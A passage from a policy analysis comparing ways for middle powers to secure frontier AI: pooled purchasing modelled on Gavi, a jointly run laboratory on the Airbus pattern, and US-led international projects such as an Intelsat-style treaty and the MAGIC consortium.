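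That is more than half of what Gavi spent on vaccines and supplies in 2024, and it would cover fewer people than live in Rwanda. A 30% discount would cut the annual bill by $288 million, to $672 million. The choice of model can affect the bill more than the discount. At the price of Claude Mythos Preview, the same use would cost $6 billion. If nine in ten users could instead manage with a model at a tenth of the Opus price, the bill would fall to about $182 million without any discount.

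A long contract at a fixed price could easily cancel the saving. The table compares a five-year contract at the discounted price with paying the list price each year, assuming the list price falls by 30% annually and use stays the same.

| Year | Fixed contract ($ million) | Falling list price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 672 | 960 |
| 2 | 672 | 672 |
| 3 | 672 | 470 |
| 4 | 672 | 329 |
| 5 | 672 | 230 |
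| Total | 3,360 | about 2,660 |

The buyer with the discount pays about $700 million more. Over five years, a price fall of about 18% a year cancels a 30% discount. The price of a given level of performance has at times fallen far faster. For systems as good as GPT-3.5, it fell 280-fold. Buyers who insist on the newest model every year will see smaller falls, and perhaps none, so they have a reason to want protection against increases. A price ceiling would give them that without locking in today's price. They could also commit to spending a sum of money instead of buying a number of tokens, so that they would get more use as prices fell.

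### The deals that developers already offer

Developers deal with governments one at a time, and none has yet sold frontier access to a large group of countries under one contract. OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for national partnerships, varies by country. According to El Español's *OpenAI y Chile firman un acuerdo* (2026), it focused on secondary schools in Greece, while in Australia it combined training, infrastructure and support for local industry.

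Chile joined in November 2026. Its memorandum with OpenAI provides for help with the science ministry's administrative work, training for civil servants and support for start-ups. It contains no commitment to invest or buy, and leaves access to the technology to separate agreements. A joint task force will choose the priorities. The US Commerce Department supports the partnership through its American SI Exports Program. ABC Color's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026) reports that the Chilean government had not published the text, and that the opposition deputy Gael Yeomans objected that the task force would let a supplier help define what the state needs before any tender. The agreement is not exclusive, so Chile could still join a collaborative, but by then its officials might have learned to work only with OpenAI's products.

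American public bodies have firmer terms. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced an agreement in September 2026 under which federal, state, local and tribal governments pay half price for usage and are exempt from the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. For ten million users, that fee would be $1.8 billion a year, nearly twice the usage bill in the example above. A collaborative would therefore need to know every part of the price to judge a discount. It should also expect introductory offers to expire, such as OpenAI's 2025 offer to federal agencies of a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency.

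Leicht considered most developers' deals with countries too limited to supply a national economy. Agreements between governments are broader but can stall over unrelated disputes. He thought the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States came closest to what middle powers need, but it had stalled by the time he wrote.

### UN and Chinese plans

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft by the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, summarises the plan. The fund would take public and private money under independent management. It would give developers from poor countries shared computing for training, along with data sets, testing tools and a library of models. This would help people build AI, but it would not buy frontier access for a health service. ITS Rio proposes copying Gavi more closely, with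 payments that rise with national income and "compute bonds", which would let an alliance borrow against future funding promised by governments and companies.

In February 2026, António Guterres put the fund's target at $3 billion. At list price, that would pay for the ten million users in the example for just over three years. Such funds were not yet firmly established by late 2026. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published that November, still lists AI development funds run by the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks among the things governments should set up.

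In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Both initiatives emphasise training, shared infrastructure and open technology, but neither offers guaranteed service from a named model. In practice, Chinese companies share far more by publishing their models' weights.

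### Electricity, skills and languages

Recent figures support Ho and colleagues' warning that poorer countries need more than access. The World Bank and its partner agencies counted 666 million people without electricity in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, but only 23% in low-income ones, where a cheaper API contract would not help the 77% who are offline.

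Skills are scarce even where electricity is available. Chile is a high-income country, yet much of its agreement with OpenAI concerns teaching officials to check a model's answers and protect sensitive information. Language is another barrier. *IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2024) tested models in 17 African languages and found that they performed much worse than in English or French. The best open model reached only 63% of the performance of GPT-4o, the best closed model. Those models are now old, but if the pattern persists, speakers of these languages have more to gain from paid access than English speakers, who can use a good open model instead.

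Supporters of a collaborative can reply that it could pay for these things too. Besides buying vaccine doses, Gavi finances refrigerators to store them and helps to strengthen health systems. Some AI programmes already work this way on a small scale. Horizon1000, a project of the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, aims to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda, according to Devex. In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026) announced a shared effort by three non-profit organisations to make AI useful to patients in poorer countries.

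The reply is convincing for cheap additions. A tenth of the $960 million would provide $9.60 per user each year for training and for collecting speech and text in neglected languages, but it would cover little of the cost of a power grid. Eligibility rules are another difficulty. To receive pneumococcal vaccine through Gavi, a country first had to reach 70% of its children with a basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Such a rule avoids waste, but it excludes the countries with the weakest services. An AI fund that required working clinics and reliable internet would have the same effect.

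Donors would also have to consider what else the money could do. Access in the example costs $96 per user per year. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the pneumococcal programme, at its initial prices, gained a year of healthy life for $83. Access for a nurse who uses AI to treat hundreds of patients might do as much good per dollar, but access for an office worker who uses it to draft letters almost certainly would not.

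### The bargaining power of joint buyers

The case for joint buying rests partly on price, but Gavi got low vaccine prices largely because its members were too poor to pay more, and because manufacturers could sell to them cheaply without lowering prices elsewhere. In 2020 Gavi paid $2.90 for a pneumococcal dose, while the US public health agency paid $137 and lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more. Many of those American countries also pool their orders, through the Pan American Health Organization. Kremer and colleagues think manufacturers might have asked Gavi for more if the scheme had included richer countries. A collaborative that put Canada and Malawi in the same contract would face this problem, and would also have to convince the developer that cheap access in Malawi would not be resold to firms in Toronto.

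Competition seems to have lowered the price more than the size of the order did. In roughly a decade of joint buying from two companies, the price fell from $3.50 to $2.90. Then the Serum Institute of India qualified as a supplier and agreed to charge $2. *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower-income countries* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2020) reports that this was 43% below the starting price. In AI, open-weight models provide the equivalent competition. Buyers can credibly threaten to use one for translation or office work, so a joint negotiator should get a good price for those uses. Joint buying helps least with the strongest cybersecurity models, which governments are most anxious to get, because developers ration them and no open model matches them.

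The American discounts also suggest that the size of the customer did not decide the price. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* announced half-price usage and no platform fee for a state of nearly 40 million people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI offers California government agencies discounted AI tools* (2026) adds that agencies need not commit to a minimum number of users or amount of spending. Three months earlier, OpenAI had offered the same 50% discount to every local government in the country, including small towns.

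Joint buying may improve other contract terms more than it lowers prices. In the GovAI Coalition, more than 300 American public agencies work together on standards for AI suppliers, according to Tech Policy Press. A demand to know how a system handles personal data is harder for a developer to ignore when it appears in hundreds of tenders than when it comes from one city. Countries could jointly ask for terms on notice periods, data storage and the right to switch suppliers.

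None of this would stop the US government from blocking a delivery, since a developer's contract cannot limit its government's powers. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that middle powers pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and use it to bargain for frontier access. The Netherlands, for example, has the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. This would be more a political alliance than a buyers' club, and most of the countries that Gavi serves have nothing comparable to contribute. Withholding the machines would also be expensive, because the Dutch company would lose the sales.

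Each member would have a reason to leave. Chatham House describes an alternative in which a country aligns fully with the United States or China in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment and lower costs. A superpower trying to break up a coalition could offer these terms to its most valuable member. The collaborative could make leaving harder by requiring deposits or several years' notice, but countries would then be slower to join.

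Leicht supports joint negotiation but has since concluded that importing is not enough. In an interview introduced by Reed, he argues that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. At the example's list price, one year of that spending would buy access for 1.3 billion people.

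## Building models in a laboratory run by middle powers

Governments that build a model themselves have a working copy and staff who can train the next one. Two plans describe how middle powers might do this together. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining existing national laboratories into one company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's Blueprint (2025) proposes gathering researchers and chips at a few central sites. Both plans argue that middle powers could compete at the frontier by pooling their resources. That claim is much harder to defend than the case for cooperating at all.

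### The Airbus precedent

In the late 1960s two American companies, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, dominated the market for jet airliners. European manufacturers each developed their own aircraft, and none reached the scale needed to compete. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, pooled money and expertise in a consortium called Airbus. Their governments supported it with finance and purchase commitments. Its first airliner, the A300, won a place in the market. Over time the partners specialised. France worked on avionics and final assembly, Germany on fuselages, Britain on wings and Spain on tail sections. Tan and colleagues, who tell this history, concede that the later A380 failed but regard Airbus as one of the most successful cases of coordinated industrial policy in modern times.

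Entering the frontier AI industry costs about as much as entering the aircraft industry did. Boeing spent $1–2 billion on the 747 in the late 1960s (roughly $10–20 billion in today's money), and the Blueprint projects that a leading AI computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028. But an aircraft design sells for decades, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Airbus could therefore enter the market years after Boeing and still find buyers for a good aircraft, while an AI laboratory that is a year late would be offering a model like those its rivals had already replaced.

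The customers differ too. In the 1960s a small number of airlines and armed forces bought the aircraft, and governments could influence many of them. AI developers serve hundreds of millions of people, who can change supplier in a minute. A new AI company would also have to compete from its first day with open-weight models that anyone can download, a kind of competition aircraft makers did not face. Tan and colleagues set out these differences in an appendix and conclude that governments will have to help mainly on the supply side, by paying for compute, talent and models. Public services could still promise to use the company's products, and would then be the nearest equivalent to the national airlines.

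### The Public AI Company

Tan and colleagues name ten possible founders: Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Each would put forward at least one "national entity" with high-level political support and frontier skills in some part of AI development. The entity could be a private company, such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory, such as Japan's RIKEN.

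These entities would together form the Public AI Company, which would do the work that benefits most from scale, mainly pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge quantity of data. The company would also share chips and expertise among its members, run a common brand and offer customers one API instead of twenty. Each national entity would then handle post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or do specialised work. The entity would adapt the model to local languages, run it in local data centres and answer to the local public. Tan and colleagues compare these entities to flag-carrier airlines. A Spanish AI company would own and operate its version of the model much as Iberia owns and flies its aircraft.

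Sharing pre-training should save much duplicated effort. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, estimate that laboratories near the frontier could move up to 70% of their pre-training money into post-training, distribution and applications. Countries such as Sweden, Singapore and Spain pay for their own language models, and Tan and colleagues complain that publicly funded models go largely unused. Private national champions have also struggled. In mid-2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the market worldwide. Mistral is a poor example for the plan, though, because it had more trouble finding consumers than building models, and shared pre-training would not bring it consumers.

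The company would start with four laboratories, because twenty would struggle to act as quickly as one. A smaller pilot could come first. Tan and colleagues think ten people could produce a basic product in three months with existing open models and 100,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of about $150,000. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.) This would be enough to test whether the laboratories can work together and whether anyone wants the product. They would learn very little about frontier training, because a data centre with 100,000 chips uses 100,000 GPU-hours every hour.

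Tan and colleagues see a commercial opening because most private companies are giving up pre-training. Leicht drew the opposite lesson from xAI's decision to rent out its compute, which he took as a sign that being second is unprofitable. Leicht's reading seems safer. Companies are leaving because the largest developers are pulling ahead and open models are reducing profits, and a publicly backed company would face both problems. It could operate without profits for longer, but only while its governments were willing to support it.

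Tan and colleagues worry that governments may lose patience. The fusion project ITER and Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, both fell behind when political and financial support wavered. Tan and colleagues also worry that governments might steer contracts to their own companies, as they think happened in Gaia-X, a European cloud project, and at the battery maker Northvolt. They therefore reject permanent national quotas and want clear milestones, with an orderly shutdown if the company misses them. Without quotas, the Public AI Company would be less like Airbus than its nickname suggests. Britain knew that it would make Airbus's wings, and a finance minister could point to the factory. A government that joined the Public AI Company might lose its share of the work to a better laboratory abroad, which would be good for the model but harder to explain to voters.

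### Running the models as a public utility

In another appendix, Tan and colleagues suggest that each national entity could operate as a public utility. They argue that AI resembles water or electricity supply because the infrastructure is expensive but serving one more customer costs very little. A regulator typically lets a utility earn a fixed percentage on the value of its pipes and plants (its regulated asset base), but no direct profit on the water or electricity it delivers. For an AI utility, those assets would include computing clusters, research infrastructure and shared data. In return, the utility would have to offer everyone an affordable API, and an independent commission would check its prices and safety.

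Chips are expensive assets for a utility because they age quickly. Tan and colleagues suggest writing them off over two or three years. If an AI utility bought a $3 billion cluster, wrote it off over three years, and was allowed an 8% return by the regulator, customers would pay $1 billion for depreciation and $240 million for the return in the first year, before electricity and staff. Writing the cluster off over 30 years, as a utility might a dam, would reduce that first-year total from $1.24 billion to $340 million.

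A utility that earns a percentage on its assets also has a reason to buy too many of them. Tan and colleagues mention this risk, and the risk that regulators grow too close to the company, and propose more flexible rules and rotating commissioners. A larger problem is that an AI utility, unlike a water company, would not have captive customers. Anyone in Lyon can use an American chatbot, so a utility that raised its prices to cover the cost of its chips would lose users and have to raise prices again. The utility model would work better for public services, which a government can require to use the utility's AI, than for the general public.

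### The Blueprint's few central sites

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's plan is closer to a new laboratory than to a merger of existing ones. It calls for a "semi-distributed" partnership with fewer core facilities than member states, because researchers work best in large groups and concentrating chips still has some advantage over scattering them. Other data centres could contribute by linking up for training or taking on separate work such as fine-tuning. The French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are developing one way to do this through federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares what the model has learned, so the data stays in the country.

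The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do. If ten governments split a $6.6 billion training run equally, each pays $660 million for a model that none of them would have paid for alone. Inference costs, however, rise with the number of users, so each country's inference bill depends on its own demand.

The partnership would run many small, exploratory experiments and a few very large training projects. Member states would supervise it, but its managers would be free to make decisions and spend money quickly. The Blueprint assumes for illustration that members would license the finished models, whereas Taylor and Tan want the "Airbus for AI" to give its base models away. Central sites should make for a stronger laboratory than a federation of four, but agreeing on where to put them would be difficult, because most members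 would be paying for researchers to move to a city in another country.

According to the Blueprint, even a partnership that fell short of the frontier would leave its members with better data sets, more computing power and engineers who understand advanced models. This is a reasonable defence of a modest budget, but it becomes less persuasive as the budget grows, because there are much cheaper ways to train engineers than an unsuccessful attempt to build a frontier model.

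### Whether the compute and money would be enough

The Blueprint acknowledges that the middle powers are far behind. It estimates that the six G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, a small fraction of the American total. If those six countries had used all their chips for a single 90-day training run, they would have had about 171 million GPU-hours, worth $256 million at the $1.50 an hour implied by *Airbus for AI*. That is roughly half the $480 million that, according to the Blueprint, it cost the American company xAI to train Grok 4, the leading run of 2025.

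The Blueprint relies more on computers that Europe was still building. In November 2025 Germany's Jupiter supercomputer was running with 24,000 GPUs, and France expected its own large machine, Alice Recoque, in 2026. The EU also planned to have five "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips each, by 2027. Together, 500,000 of these chips would provide about $1.6 billion worth of computing in 90 days at the same hourly price, and would take about five months to match the leading training run that the Blueprint projects for 2027. The calculation is rough because newer chips do more per hour and cost more to rent, but it supports the Blueprint's claim that pooled machines could train a frontier model. The gigafactories would have to open on time, and European companies and universities would have to do without them for those five months.

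The result depends heavily on the cost projections:

| Year | Leading training run ($ billion) | Leading computing cluster ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

The Blueprint gets these figures by extending past trends. For training runs, it multiplies the cost of training Grok 4 by 2.4 each year. For clusters, it multiplies the $3 billion cost of the hardware behind Grok 3 by 1.9 each year. If the first trend continued for two more years, a training run would cost about $38 billion in 2030.

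These figures underestimate what a laboratory needs. The training figures leave out staff, and the cluster figures cover only chips, servers and networking. Each figure covers a single run or cluster, but leading developers may undertake several in a year. The Blueprint also cites much higher forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the Blueprint's figure for that year. If he was right, the five gigafactories would fall far short.

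Spending in 2026 suggests that the higher forecasts are closer, but it is not conclusive. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make capital investments of more than $700 billion this year, much of it for AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close. That is more than a hundred times what the Blueprint says a leading cluster would cost in 2026. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the five companies also build data centres to serve their customers, and some of the money is not for AI. A joint laboratory would only need to pay for training, the experiments that come before it, and its members' own use.

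The Blueprint responds to the spending gap by arguing that money is not the only thing that matters, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which spent less and produced models "below but comparable to" the frontier. Yet elsewhere it rejects copying the leading developers because slightly weaker models would put its members at a disadvantage. Countries could download DeepSeek's models instead of building their own if those models are good enough. If they are not, DeepSeek is poor evidence that a cheaper laboratory can reach the frontier.

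### Whether the researchers would come

According to the Blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from countries other than the United States and China or currently work in one. This includes a researcher born in France who has spent twenty years in California, and one from a country that would never be a member. The figure therefore counts researchers with some tie to the rest of the world, and can't be used to work out how many already work there or would move.

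It also measures academic fame, since the Blueprint took the list from Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning". Someone may have thousands of citations for work from a decade ago, while an engineer who knows how to keep 100,000 chips training without a crash may have published nothing. The Blueprint notes that frontier developers depend on trade secrets, so citation counts will miss much of the relevant knowledge.

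The Blueprint suggests that good salaries, powerful computers and a public mission would attract researchers who distrust secretive companies. Some would surely come. But Meta also had plenty of money and chips, and the Blueprint says Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. A new laboratory would have to recruit such researchers, probably under some pressure to keep salaries in line with civil-service pay scales.

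Data seems a smaller obstacle. Most training data is public, and members could share the cost of the expensive part, paying experts to label and correct examples. They could also add data from their own industries and public bodies. However, Tan and colleagues point out that national laboratories are unusually nervous about legal risks such as copyright claims, and a laboratory that answered to ten governments might be even more cautious.

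### American chips and American coding tools

A joint laboratory would protect its members from losing access to a finished model, but it would still need American technology to build one. The Blueprint says in two endnotes that computing power means, in practice, American GPUs, and that the plans for European data centres assume continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell.

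Dependence on chips is less dangerous than dependence on an API, because a cutoff would take longer to do harm. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers lost the model the same day and had no time to negotiate. If the US government stopped chip exports to a joint laboratory, the laboratory could presumably keep using the chips it already had and running its existing models. It would fall behind over the following year or two as American developers moved to newer hardware, but its members could negotiate in the meantime.

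In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Leicht argues that the United States would have good reason to block the sale of the chips. American officials worry that if they refuse to sell to China, China will develop its own. They do not have this worry about Europe, because it could not replace American chips within five years. A government that considered Fable 5 too dangerous for the open market would also be unlikely to welcome a foreign project to build something similar beyond its control.

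Leicht also points out that the laboratory would need AI to develop its own models. Engineers at the leading companies now rely on coding agents, which are models that write and test software with little supervision, and the best of these are American. A researcher who left San Francisco for Paris and lost access to them would work much more slowly. The laboratory could buy licences for as long as American companies were willing to sell them, and meanwhile train its own coding agent. It could also use Chinese open-weight agents, but would then start more slowly.

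The coalition would have some bargaining power because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential equipment and memory. Leicht thinks members could offer the United States continued exclusive access to these goods in return for a share of the chips made with them. He also hopes that Americans would expect the project to fail, as earlier attempts to catch up did, and so would not bother to stop the first deliveries. That hope is hard to reconcile with the size of the project he describes.

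### What a serious attempt would demand

Leicht published *The Moonshot* in June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. He wrote it both for readers who would take it as a plan and for those who would take it as proof that the plan could never work. He complains that governments talk about having their own frontier AI but fund small research programmes that could not produce it.

Leicht estimates that the laboratory would cost $500 billion over four years, which he calls an educated guess. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies are investing in 2026. The total is more than twelve times the $40 billion it would cost, by the Blueprint's figures, to buy one leading cluster each year from 2025 to 2028. Leicht's estimate is higher because it covers an entire laboratory that keeps up with the frontier, including its staff. He thinks the laboratory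 would need about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H100. The planned gigafactories would have about a sixth as many chips.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposes that members pay their full contributions on the first day, with no way to get the money back, so that the United States could not tempt them to leave halfway through. The money would fund a private company that copied the structure of existing frontier laboratories and hired their engineers at very high salaries. Each government would appoint a "czar" who understood the technology, and only the czars would carry messages between the company and the politicians.

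Leicht says the project must begin as large as possible and should not give its money to any existing institution, which is almost the reverse of starting with four existing laboratories and a $150,000 trial. Both approaches make sense for their purposes. A small start lets a company that wants to adapt and distribute open models find out cheaply what customers need, but it does not suit a race in which the cost of entry keeps rising. Leicht estimates that a six-month delay would add at least another $100 billion to that cost.

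He does not expect the project to make its money back soon. He compares it with a warplane, which governments buy for security, not for profit. Sales to public services and companies would bring in some revenue, but he doubts that Europe would be good at selling software. The comparison may help persuade a defence ministry, but a finance minister would notice that a warplane stays useful for decades, much longer than an AI model.

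Membership is the weakest part of the plan. Ideally, Leicht would include the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. In *The Moonshot* he considers the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan unlikely to join reliably, because they value their relationships with Washington and need its security guarantees. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia and let others join later. But without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would have less to bargain with for chips and fewer governments to share the cost. The United States could also put pressure on the remaining members with tariffs or by withholding intelligence, including intelligence about Ukraine.

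Leicht's support for the project is therefore conditional, and he thinks it probably won't happen. He would first try to trade computing capacity for access. A country would host a large data centre, built within one or two years, for an American developer that was short of inference capacity. In return, the developer would promise that country's businesses the same models it sold in the United States. He would turn to the joint laboratory if Washington blocked such deals and governments became willing to pay. guywj suggests that middle powers first form a coalition to bargain for access, then use it to build a model if bargaining fails. If bargaining worked, they would avoid the enormous expense of building one. If bargaining took two years and failed, Leicht's estimate of the cost of delay implies that the laboratory would by then cost at least $400 billion more.

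### Betting on a different technology

Middle powers might avoid some of this expense if they stopped trying to build what American companies already build. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU form a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to share the costs of frontier development and explore other methods. One example it gives is physical intelligence, AI that understands and acts in the physical world, which could lead to advances in robotics. The current approach depends on ever more data and compute and may run into limits. Even if it doesn't, research on other methods might find ways to train models more cheaply.

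The Blueprint makes a similar case for algorithms that improve reasoning, and adds reliability as a goal. Banks, hospitals and other high-value users need to trust a system before they depend on it, and the Blueprint argues that countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to provide systems they can trust.

A cheaper method would help a small laboratory only while it kept the method secret. If it published the method, American companies could use it too, with far more chips. Secrecy would be difficult in a partnership of many countries that shared research findings. Robotics looks more promising, because a rival that copied the software would still lack the factories, the machines and the data they produce, all of which Europe, Japan and South Korea have. But a model that controls robots would not help a tax office or find flaws in a bank's software, so members that wanted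 those services would still have to import them.

### When a joint laboratory would pay off

Winter-Levy and his co-authors, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, offer a way to compare these choices. They describe four scenarios that differ in the speed of AI progress and the size of the frontier premium, or how far the best systems lead cheaper ones: "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Huge amounts of compute produce dramatic improvements, developers prevent rivals from copying their models, and the US government sharply restricts access to the best models.

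Members would most want a laboratory of their own in this scenario, but they would also find it hardest to build one. The lead would come from compute, which they lack, and the United States would have a strong reason to keep its chips at home. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best option for some countries in this scenario may be a position in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without. They consider such leverage useful in almost every scenario.

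A joint laboratory has better prospects if the premium is large but progress is slow. Members would still have good reason to want frontier models, and they would have several years to build data centres, recruit staff and recover from mistakes. Each model they trained would also stay useful for longer. But governments must commit the money before they know how fast progress will be.

If the premium is small, a $500 billion laboratory is hard to justify however fast AI progresses, because members could download something nearly as good. A small version of the Public AI Company could still be worthwhile. It could adapt open models to local languages, run them in local data centres and keep a team together in case developers stopped publishing their weights. If progress were fast, the team would have to replace its models often, but it would not have to train each one from scratch.

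### What existed by late 2026

The closest thing to a working example involves sharing a model across borders more than building one. Taylor and Tan describe how a coalition of laboratories and cloud providers pooled computing power to offer Apertus, an open-source language model developed in Switzerland, free to users around the world. A non-profit organisation, the Public AI Inference Utility, provides the service, which may answer a question using computers in Switzerland, Austria, Singapore, Norway or Australia.

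Apertus shows that such a coalition can run a common service without a treaty. This is the easier part of the "Airbus for AI", since Switzerland had already built the model, and Taylor and Tan accept that open models of this kind trail the frontier. It would be harder for several countries to agree on an expensive training run, and then on another once the first model was outdated.

Governments have recently been more willing to agree on rules. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which more than 20 leaders endorsed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists its main demands:

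- Companies should test advanced models before release and allow independent evaluations.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should consider a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The statement is not binding and does not set up a laboratory or any other body. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, it does not openly call for a slowdown either. In November the Dutch government published a further declaration, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which refers to making advanced AI "widely available to all" and laying the foundations for its safe adoption.

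The September signatories included several countries that would be valuable partners in a joint laboratory, among them Canada, Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore. Britain, France and Japan were not on the initial list, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The statement concerned safety, so their absence is not evidence of whether they would help pay for a laboratory. The signatories' demands would also apply to their own laboratory. If it reached the frontier, it would have to test its models before release and open them to independent evaluators, which would further delay a laboratory that had started late.

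## Building models in a project that includes the United States

A laboratory run by middle powers would depend on American chips and coding tools, both of which the US government could withhold. The government would have less reason to withhold them if the United States were a member, and the United States could also supply most of the money and compute. In return, the other members would have to accept American leadership. They would also need some assurance that the United States would keep sharing the models after the project succeeded.

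### Three designs

Belfield's partnership, which he sets out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would join the US government with its allies and with Western chip, cloud and AI companies. His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin led the work, and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands and Norway paid part of the cost. What they got back in subcontracts, technology and early access depended on which of three tiers they belonged to. Belfield would build the AI partnership in phases:

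1. The members agree on a pilot project and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, because companies will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster, trains one frontier model on it and gives the members access.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a larger cluster and a new model, and face the same decision again every one to two years.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively for a time, and private developers join it.
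5. The partnership negotiates with rivals such as China, which it would not admit, and lets them monitor some of its work as countries do under arms control treaties.

Under Belfield's proposal, companies outside the partnership would have to wait for the newest chips. In the meantime, they could train smaller models or build on the partnership's. The proposal would not prohibit anyone from training a frontier model, but for a company that needed a million of the newest chips, selling them exclusively to the partnership would have much the same effect as a ban.

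The research organisation Forethought prefers a treaty. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) makes the historical case for copying Intelsat, the body that ran the first global satellite network. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a plan with voting shares and a draft treaty. The plan defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because Forethought hopes China will join later.

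The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to train models on a much larger scale than they could otherwise afford. Members would promise not to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Forethought expects many of these details to be wrong and offers them to give others something specific to criticise.

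Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, make the most far-reaching proposal, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatories would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above a set size, and would stop exporting AI chips to countries that did not comply. The consortium would work in a highly secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, with computers cut off from the internet. It would first try to build systems that it could prove safe and that were as capable as existing models, and would stop if it failed. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and links it to a global cap on compute.

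| | Allied partnership | "Intelsat for AGI" | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else may train frontier models | Anyone who can get the chips | In member countries, only those with the project's approval | Nobody |
| Main means of enforcement | Preferential chip sales | Treaty, and loss of AI trade for countries that break the rules | Global moratorium, cloud companies and export controls |
| Who decides | The United States, after consulting the others | Member countries, with votes weighted by ownership | Left open |
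| Place of China | Outside, with monitoring agreements | Possible later member | Possible joint leader |

MAGIC's suggested limit shows how hard a permanent ban would be to maintain. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2023, but by Belfield's figures GPT-4 had already used twenty times as many. They would lower the limit as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept falling tenfold every two years, the limit would have to be about thirty times lower by late 2026, and far more computers would need monitoring.

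MAGIC would also share less with its members than the other designs, at least at first. It would start by sharing scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, and would release general-purpose models only once it judged them safe. A country that wanted an AI service for its tax office might wait a long time. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately do not address whether governments would agree to the plan.

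### How Intelsat began and ended

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. A report from Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite communications system, and Kennedy announced both in May. The United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The government also wanted to forestall a plan by the telephone company AT&T for a satellite network that needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries. It favoured satellites in a much higher orbit, where they stay above one point on the Earth, because they could work with simpler ground stations.

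In August 1962 Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. According to Forethought, the US government decided within a month to keep the talks out of the UN, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to want equal votes. The European governments negotiated as a bloc. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

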